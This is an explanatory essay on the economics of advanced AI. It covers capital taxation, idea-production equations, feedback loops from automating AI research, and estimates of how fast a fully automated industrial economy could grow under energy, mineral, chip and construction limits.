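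A larger market can make up for a shorter lead over competitors. An invention that costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year must stay ahead for five years to break even, ignoring interest. If the market grows fivefold, one year is enough. The reward for inventing therefore falls only if leads shorten faster than markets grow. Governments can also fund research directly.

Competition could also lead to a crash. The BIS finds that as AI companies spend more to keep up with each other, the sector's total revenue minus its costs falls and could become negative. Canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s were all real advances, but they attracted too much investment, and the booms ended in recessions. According to Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, the economy keeps a higher level of capital after such a boom if investors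 build enough before they lose confidence. Otherwise, it falls back. A crash could therefore delay rapid growth by years without making it impossible.

### Taxes and redistribution

Governments could give people without wages or capital a share of the output. A tax on capital income would slow reinvestment, but the return in the example is high enough for growth to continue even under a heavy tax. A tax of 50 percent lowers the return from 45 to 22.5 percent, and with an aversion of 2, growth falls from 21.5 to about 10 percent. Growth would stop completely at a tax of about 96 percent. A country that taxed capital heavily on its own might lose investment to other countries.

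A constant tax on consumption would discourage saving less, because owners would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or later. It could also support demand by moving income to people who spend most of what they get. But some of that spending may go abroad. In *The Reverse Big Push (2026)*, a model of self-fulfilling automation, a transfer to residents enlarges the local market only by the part they spend at home.

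*The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a different result about capital taxes because it studies how many tasks firms automate rather than how much owners reinvest. In its model, a tax on capital income doesn't change how many tasks firms automate, since it lowers profits without changing which tasks are worth automating. A tax on each automated task does change it, if the tax equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating the task. The government could spend the revenue on retraining workers, which would reduce the loss and the tax over time.

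Public ownership would make the saving rate a political decision. If a government owned all the machines in the example and voters preferred to receive 90 percent of output as income, the remaining 10 percent would only be enough to replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop unless technology improved.

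## Whether automated research can make growth accelerate without limit

An economy run by machines can grow quickly with the technology it already has, but a singularity requires technology to improve faster as output rises. Automating research is the most direct way to do this, because a larger economy could build more automated researchers as well as more factories. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends mainly on how much harder each discovery is than the last.

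### The equation for producing ideas

Most growth models describe research with a version of one equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. Effort can mean the number of researchers, or research spending adjusted for wages.

The number λ describes the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, so twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

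The number β describes diminishing returns to research. If β is 2 and effort stays the same, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter. Keeping growth steady would then take four times as many researchers if λ is 1, and more than six times as many if λ is 0.75. (The φ in the earlier models is 1−β, so Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 means a β of 3.)

When technology grows at a steady rate, the equation implies

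growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort = λ/β

This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is easier to measure than λ or β alone because estimating it requires only two growth rates.

As long as all researchers are people, their number limits growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. That is much faster than population growth, so it can't continue forever. Machine researchers could multiply far more quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year. By the end of the decade, technology would be about 50 times better, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. But this calculation takes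 the growth of the machine workforce as given, so it leaves out any effect of better technology on that growth. If the workforce kept growing at the same rate, technology would eventually improve at a fast but constant rate.

### How automation closes the loop

The simplest feedback loop needs only software. Suppose machines do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of that software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

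growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If the return to research, λ/β, is greater than one, each improvement speeds up the next and A becomes infinite at a finite date, but if it is less than one, progress slows down.

For example, suppose that λ is 1 and better software raises the number of machine researchers from 1,000 to 2,000. If β is 0.8, progress now takes 1.74 times as much effort, so the 2,000 researchers improve software 15 percent faster than the 1,000 did. If β is 1.2, progress takes 2.3 times as much effort, and improvement slows by 13 percent.

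A singularity in this model means infinitely efficient software, which is not the same as infinite output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI systems could improve very quickly at the narrow abilities with little effect on the rest of the economy.

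The loop can affect output growth only if it includes other kinds of research and the production of goods. Including them also strengthens the loop, because higher output pays for more chips and research.

### Counting doublings

Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in a single condition. Growth keeps accelerating, and reaches a singularity, if

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

Machines do a fraction f_Y of production, f_S of software research, f_H of hardware research and f_A of general research in the rest of the economy.

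The condition compares a doubling of the AI workforce with the growth that follows from it. The size of this workforce depends on how many chips the economy buys, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. If the workforce doubles, four things happen:

- Output rises by f_Y doublings, which pays for that many more chips.
- Effort in software research rises by f_S doublings. The returns to software research are 1, so software improves by the same amount.
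- Effort in hardware research rises by f_H doublings. The returns are 5, so chips improve by 5f_H doublings.
- General research raises output by another 0.53f_A doublings, which pays for still more chips.

These effects multiply one another, so their doublings add up. If the total is more than one, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling. The table shows the total for several cases.

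| What machines do | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production, no research | 1 | Steady |
| All software research, nothing else | 1 | Steady |
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 | No singularity |
| 20 percent of hardware research, nothing else | 1 | Steady |
| 13.3 percent of everything | 1 | Steady |
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | Singularity |

The first row shows the AK growth described earlier. In the second row, software research on its own is at the dividing line, so a little automation elsewhere is enough for a singularity. If the returns to software research were 0.9 instead of 1, fully automating it would not be enough by itself.

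The fifth row is the most surprising because it implies that automating just over 13 percent of everything would bring the economy to the threshold of a singularity. Hardware research accounts for two thirds of the row's total. If its returns were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 28 percent.

The condition also assumes no bottlenecks, so each f stays the same as the AI workforce grows. This requires an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. When the elasticity is below one, f must be read as AI's share of each activity's costs, and this share falls as AI labour becomes plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.5, if nobody automates any new tasks, one doubling of the AI workforce reduces a cost share of 13.3 percent to 7.1 percent and the total from 1 to 0.54.

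So the condition shows that the feedback could be strong enough for a singularity once 13 percent of the economy is automated, if automation then continued at the speed calculated earlier. It doesn't show that automating 13 percent would be enough by itself.

### Where the estimates come from

The high estimate of returns to hardware research comes from the history of computer chips. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over the same period, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, which gives returns of about 5. Engineers could keep making transistors smaller during that period. The equation doesn't include physical limits, so we can't use it to predict how long such returns will last.

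Software matters more to the argument because automation may reach software research first. Estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of one, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found 0.83 for chess programs (range 0.53 to 1.12). Ho and Whitfill (2025) found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but only the language-model range, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above one. Language models are also more relevant here than chess engines, which are a narrow kind of software, but they have a short history.

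The result depends heavily on how researchers measure efficiency. The next table takes four estimates that Tadepalli collected and compares each with staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, to get the implied returns.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
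| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Language-model improvements that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The other changes account for a gain of only 2.6 times over those 11 years. If most software improvements help only when companies also train larger models, a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips will be much weaker than the other three rows suggest.

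Counting only staff also understates research effort, because companies have been giving their researchers much more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's main estimate of the returns is 1.07, but the same efficiency gains would imply returns of only 0.82 if computing power for experiments grew fourfold a year and made up half of research effort. Since staff, computing power and spending all grew together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether software research could sustain its own acceleration, and Davidson and colleagues' value of 1 is best read as a rough middle estimate.

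### When weak links remain but keep shrinking

Davidson and colleagues' basic condition leaves out weak links, but Jones and Tonetti's model includes them. Their measure Φ, introduced earlier, must be above one for a singularity if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The formula is

Φ = (λ/β) × (w + m × k/(1−k))

Here w is the percentage by which workers improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, m is the same percentage for machines, and k is the long-run capital share. The term k/(1−k) accounts for the extra machines that higher output makes it possible to build.

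Jones and Tonetti set λ/β at one third and w at 0.5. The Φ of 0.95 given earlier for private business comes from an m of 4.13, and the Φ of 2.06 for the computer industry comes from an m of 9.96. The research equation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much ideas improve machines.

Both results require a capital share of about 36.4 percent, but the March draft's formula for that share gives 41 percent with the parameter printed beside it. At 41 percent, Φ would be 1.13 for private business, and the more cautious case would also end in a singularity. The draft's two parameters for how hard different tasks are to automate, 3.46 and 3.93, are probably listed in the wrong order. If they are swapped, the formula gives 36.4 percent and both published results follow.

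Jones and Tonetti also give a rough version of Φ that uses more familiar quantities:

Φ ≈ (worker improvement + automation rate/(1−s)) ÷ output growth

In private business, workers improve by 0.5 percent a year, firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, s is 0.3, and output grows by 3 percent a year. These values give a Φ of 0.98. Using the computer industry's automation rate of 4 percent instead raises Φ to 2.07.

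In this version, Φ depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. If the true rate in private business were half the estimate, Φ would fall to 0.57. If only s changed, Φ would be 0.88 at s = 0.2 and 1.3 at s = 0.5.

The calculation shows that a singularity is possible even when tasks are poor substitutes, as long as automation never stops. But it gives little reason to expect one, because the result requires machines throughout the economy to improve as fast as computers have. Tractors, boilers and cranes have always improved far more slowly. AI might speed them up that much, but as Jones and Tonetti say, that would be a break with the past.

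### Weak links inside research

Research has weak links of its own. Developing a drug, for example, involves finding a target, designing a compound and testing it in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to these steps. (Jones also co-wrote the paper with Aghion that earlier sections discussed.)

In the main example, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, and machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could perfect only half of those tasks, and the rest still depended on equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Both figures assume that laboratories move money from the perfected tasks to the others.

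Much larger gains are possible if machines also take over tasks that people do now. The table shows how much faster progress could become if machines were infinitely good at every task they did.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |
| 99 percent | 22,500 times |

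A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent they are. If they took over 60 percent, they would have to become about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, but if they took over 80 percent, about 10 times would be enough.

Full automation without better machines would speed up research only modestly. If machines do half of all research tasks today, having them take over the rest with the same average productivity would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. For a singularity, the machine researchers would then have to improve themselves and multiply.

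Without that feedback, even a large speed-up is temporary. Suppose β is 3, the value Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues. If research suddenly became nine times as effective, technology would at first grow nine times as fast. But unless research effort kept rising, growth would return to its old rate by the time technology had slightly more than doubled.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some direct support. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the elasticity was below one in all of them and close to 0.5 in the typical field. But they estimated it from differences between members of research teams, so it may not apply to machines. The elasticity should also matter less in fields where almost all the work is thinking. Benjamin Jones expects superhuman AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might speed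 up drug development or particle physics only modestly, since both rely on experiments.

Slow fields can hold back fast ones, as in Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which weak links limit progress within each field and then limit how much the faster fields can add to the economy. This weakens any argument that self-improving software leads directly to a growth singularity. It is less of a problem for Davidson and colleagues' argument, in which automation spreads to hardware and the rest of the economy.

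### More tasks and cheaper machine researchers

AI systems can improve at research by learning new tasks or by doing familiar ones with less computing power. Tadepalli calls these capability and efficiency. In a model with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, Tadepalli shows that AI progress can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

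If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research, while if only capability improves, the same chips must be spread over more tasks. For example, an AI company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more can never do more research than 10,000 researchers could, however many tasks the machines learn. Efficiency gains raise the effective number of researchers, as population growth does in older growth models.

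Both kinds of improvement must have returns above one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a yearly improvement of 0.92 by research growth of 0.86 (both in logarithms) to get returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The returns to capability are then 3.45.

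Both conditions hold at these central values, but when Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the published ranges, both held in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against treating 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

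The capability estimate of 3.45 is also less certain than it looks. It is based on 96 test tasks that METR timed people doing, and it assumes longer research tasks follow the same pattern. Real research includes work that is hard to turn into a test, such as deciding which problem is worth a year's effort. If AI systems learned that kind of work more slowly, people would remain a weak link for longer.

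### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run machine researchers. AI companies also use chips for experiments, such as training a small AI model to see whether a new method works. If a company had a million machine researchers but no more chips for experiments than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

This limit is less serious if researchers can make up for fewer experiments with more thinking, for instance by planning experiments more carefully or predicting their results from earlier ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question. According to Tadepalli, estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power range from zero to values at which one easily replaces the other.

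This range covers almost every possible outcome. Suppose experiments account for half of a company's research costs. Under the weak-link formula, an infinite supply of machine researchers would multiply research output by at most 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.2, by 2 at 0.5 and by 16 at 0.8. At an elasticity of one or above, there would be no limit.

Better machine researchers could also learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Each 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, came with an improvement in taste that had the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments.

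*TasteVal* then put this result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Under one forecaster's settings, where a doubling takes about 8 points, better taste alone led to ever faster progress in 51 percent of simulations. With the measured value of 4.6 points, this rose to 88 percent. Both figures depend on the assumption that taste keeps improving at the same rate far beyond the models that *TasteVal* tested. That is a big assumption, because taste is hard to measure even in people.

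Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since the first coding agents appeared, but say it has been rising. Their calculation leaves out the improvement in taste. If AI systems directed all experiments, and experiments took half of research spending, better taste would add about 7.5 percent per point, half of the required 15 percent.

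In a 2026 research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation very loose. They say that shortages of data, experiments and computing power might cause an acceleration to fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A growing economy could buy more chips and so loosen the limit on experiments. Progress would then depend on how fast factories could make chips and power stations could supply them with electricity. Software researchers could not speed up either of these by themselves.

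### How many researchers can work at once

The research equation has another weakness, which becomes serious when the number of researchers becomes very large. With a λ of 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's worth of research would take 17 minutes. No real research team could do this, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

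In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that models of automated research have overlooked limits on how much research can be done in parallel. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second identical research team only repeats the first team's discoveries. Extra researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

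AI research has the same difficulty. Some of the calculations in training a model depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs at once but don't make each run faster. A million machine researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. They couldn't try every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

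Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model. This includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then limits the pace of research.

The outcome depends on how fast those means improve. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7, so that in the usual model each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers and speeds up progress. Trammell's three cases would then look like this:

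- Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers who can work at once. The limit never matters, and after ten doublings software improves eight times as fast as at the start.
- Each doubling raises that number by only 80 percent. Progress still accelerates towards a singularity, but after ten doublings it is only 2.8 times as fast.
- Each doubling raises it by 62 percent, just enough to make up for diminishing returns. Progress continues at a constant rate, and there is no singularity.

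Estimates of the returns to research can't distinguish between these cases, because they come from a time when researchers were scarce and the difficulty of working in parallel was rarely the main limit. A return above one is still necessary for a singularity in software, but no longer sufficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the related point that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, in which case each additional researcher would help less than a constant λ implies.

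The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their quality. AI systems could become better at choosing problems. Copies of the same system can share code and results without years of training, and they would not leave to start rival companies. Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together, and still thinks automation will probably cause a technological explosion. But today's AI systems tend to think alike, and a hundred copies of Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

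Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They could then see when extra agents began to repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating, and whether better coordination tools allowed larger groups to be useful. The fixed time limit matters because research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and in a long experiment researchers could mistake that difficulty for the inefficiency of working in parallel.

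## How fast machines, factories and energy supply can multiply

Once labour is no longer the bottleneck, growth is limited by how long capital takes to reproduce itself. Even with better designs and machines doing all the work, some of those machines have to dig ore, pour concrete and build power stations before there can be more machines.

### Robots and power plants

Suppose an economy contains only robots and power plants. In a year, a robot can build either one robot or half a power plant, and each power plant can run five robots. The economy starts with 140 robots and 28 power plants. If 100 robots build robots and the other 40 build power plants, a year later there are 100 more robots and 20 more power plants. Both have grown by 71 percent, so the economy can grow at the same rate the next year. If all 140 robots had built robots instead, there would be 280 robots but only enough power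 for 140.

This 71 percent is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate it can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of goods. In the example, each new robot takes one robot-year of work, plus another 0.4 for its share of a power plant, so the rate is 1/1.4. If robots became ten times easier to build, growth would rise only to 200 percent, because most of the work would then go into power plants. If instead power plants took twice as much work, growth would fall to 56 percent.

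The economy also needs the right mix of capital. With 140 robots and only 14 power plants, half the robots would stand idle until the others had built more plants.

In this example, new robots start work only at the end of the year. If they started as soon as they left the factory, they would build more robots within the same year, and the economy would double in just under a year. The estimates below are continuous growth rates. At a rate of g a year, output multiplies by e^g each year and doubles in about 0.69/g years, so a rate of 0.59 means growth of 80 percent a year.

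### Adding up 398 sectors

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this idea to the American economy. It uses the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder adds figures for the buildings and equipment each sector holds and how fast they wear out.

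Binder also adds two new sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that sells computing. All the other sectors buy from these two instead of employing people. Nothing else about production changes, so a steel mill uses as much ore and electricity per tonne as it did in 2017. For each good, the following must hold:

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × stock held as capital

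The von Neumann growth rate is the rate g at which all 400 sectors can grow together with nothing left over for consumption. In the example above, nothing wears out or gets used up, so the equations are 100 = g × 140 for robots and 20 = g × 28 for power plants.

The fastest-growing economy mostly makes capital goods. Construction accounts for about 20 percent of its output, compared with 5 percent today, and machinery for 17 percent, compared with 1 percent. The real economy would need several years to reach this mix. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that this growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. The estimates measure physical output, and Binder doesn't convert them into gross domestic product because prices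 would change so much.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as the model includes more costs. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it. "Emergency use" means that plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stop only for normal maintenance. In the last column, plants never stop, even for maintenance.

| Added to the model | Plants used as today | Emergency use | Running all week |
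|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery times | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would double in 1.2 years at emergency use and in about nine months if its plants ran all week. If it consumed part of its output, these times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. The consumption figures match the saving condition given earlier, with an aversion of 1.5 and impatience of 10 percent a year. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.23, means growth of 26 percent a year. For comparison, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* notes that China's electricity production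 grew by about 14 percent a year between 2004 and 2007.

The rates are also higher than those from simpler models. With Jones and Tonetti's figures for the whole economy, growth would be 35 percent a year if owners reinvested everything. Much of today's capital, such as housing and hospitals, doesn't help to make more machines, and Binder's fastest-growing economy does without most of it.

The result is not specific to American industry. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries, using coarser, 45-sector tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with 0.54 for the United States.

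These are maximum rates, and reaching them would require nearly all investment to go into the right sectors. Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That is fair, but the analyses do show that if machines could do all the industrial work, today's slow growth in the capital stock would not be good evidence that growth had to stay slow.

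Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. If all the workers released from the other tasks could do that one, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, this would take about five years. Labour would then become a bottleneck again unless firms had already automated the last task, which Binder expects them to do.

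### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour, roughly what a person would cost. A robot that worked all 8,760 hours of the year would do about $260,000 worth of work. If its body cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The $1 million robot in the earlier threshold example would take about 19 years.

The $30,000 price assumes mass production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but makers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, and their parts are similar to a car's. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about 20 weeks. A $30,000 robot would take six months to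 do so if it could do only 2,000 hours of useful work a year.

The example also assumes that the robot can do an hour's work as well as a person. Today's robots may lack the dexterity and intelligence for this, but Binder expects advanced AI to solve the problem. The value of $30 an hour applies only to the first robots, because a large supply of them would drive down the price of their work.

Robots and the machines that replace office workers also need computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would match a human brain. On that estimate, and because the server runs longer hours than people work, it could replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each.

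The brain estimates that Restrepo cites are between ten and a thousand times higher, which would raise the cost to between $33,000 and $3.3 million per worker. Binder tests only the lower end of this range. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, but doubts that such costs would last, since AI of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. This argument is plausible, but it relies on technical progress that the model otherwise leaves out.

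The economy would take longer to double than the six weeks in which a robot could pay for itself. The first robot can go into a factory that already has power and materials, but doubling the number of robots would also require more factories, steel mills and power plants. Even if labour were free, growth at emergency use would be only 0.85 a year.

### Estimated drag from each physical limit

The next table shows how each change, made on its own, affects the growth rate of 0.79. This rate is for emergency use and already includes the cost of robots and computing.

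| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need five times as much capital | 0.78 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas production needs five times as much capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels (2030 costs) | 0.50 | 17 months |
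| Solar power with four hours of battery storage replaces fossil fuels (2030 costs) | 0.45 | 18 months |

**Building time.** Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay is only about half the construction time because builders add materials gradually. A delay costs more when growth is fast, since capital tied up in a building site could have been multiplying elsewhere. If all new capital takes L years to come into use, then

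growth with the delay = growth without it × e^(−L × growth with the delay)

A one-year delay lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. With the same delay, machines ten times as productive would raise it only to about 1.6, and machines a hundred times as productive to about 3.2.

Such a delay would also rule out a singularity, according to Ord's proof about loops with a minimum duration. How fast growth could get would depend on how much technology could shorten the delay.

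Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. Miners would have to turn to poorer ore, and when the metal content halves, they have to process twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Copper ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.37 percent in an economy twice today's size and 0.15 percent in one ten times as large. At about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

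Poorer ores hardly slow growth at first because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Iron, which matters far more to this economy, is plentiful. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times as large. Binder therefore estimates that poorer ores would lower growth by about 0.02. This estimate is convincing for the first few doublings but not beyond a tenfold expansion, where, as Binder says, the method probably breaks down.

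About half of the world's recoverable oil remains, roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal could support an even larger one, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

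Solar and nuclear power avoid these limits, but they need more capital than fossil fuels do. At 2023 costs, solar power with four hours of storage lowers growth to 0.37 per year, a doubling time of nearly two years. One reader pointed out, and Binder agrees, that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable solar grid, so growth could be even slower.

The main estimate of 0.59 probably understates how much the shift away from fossil fuels slows growth. It accounts for the shift by doubling the capital that mining and fuel production need, which lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70. The direct estimates for electrified grids are 0.45 and 0.50. With the same building delays and consumption as in the first table, these would fall to about 0.20 and 0.23, or growth of roughly 22 to 25 percent a year. That would be fast, but below the 30 percent a year that Davidson sets as the threshold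 for explosive growth.

Some critics of the series expect advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. The input-output tables average these chips together with simpler electronics, whose production is easier to expand. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. Chipmakers also have to run real production batches to find out why some chips fail, and better analysis can't replace these trials.

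Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If factories took a long time to build, firms could start more of them earlier. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years and a chip factory took three years to build, the industry would have to plan today for almost six times its present output. This would be expensive but possible if money can buy faster expansion, but extra spending would not help if a supplier could only learn to make more machines by slow trial and error. Binder says the series does not examine this bottleneck in detail, and that it may be obscured by being grouped into a larger sector.

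Some evidence about chips applies only before full automation. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit the expansion of chip factories until 2034, though they think output could still grow a great deal. Machines that could do their jobs would remove that limit. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* also assumes less than full automation, since it considers AI that does only digital office work, at ten times human speed. Neither source shows how fast fully automated chip factories could multiply, so chips remain the least certain of these limits.

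### Production methods for a faster economy

Today's factories suit an economy with expensive workers and slow growth. Binder argues that an automated economy would use different methods and grow considerably faster, even without new inventions. It would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Removing these and shortening construction times to match current best practice gives a growth rate of about 0.88. This is probably the safest of the possible gains, because what is removed is clearly there for people.

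Short-lived equipment also becomes more attractive when investors require higher returns. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another that does the same work costs $80 and lasts ten years. The yearly cost of owning a machine is its price times the sum of the return investors require and the fraction that wears out each year. If investors require 5 percent, the first machine costs $8.30 a year and the second $12. If they require 60 percent, because other investments grow that fast, the first costs $63 a year and the second $56.

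Cheap robots may make older, labour-intensive production methods useful again. Since 1947, American firms have used more and more machinery to save labour, so each unit of output now requires more capital and the economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved. Once robots were cheap, an old-fashioned steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern one.

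With these changes combined, Binder's central range for the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper part of this range is speculative. The possible savings from short-lived equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new methods, and the range leaves out consumption.

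New technology could raise the limit further. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* studies energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than about 10% a day, however much everything else improves. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year.

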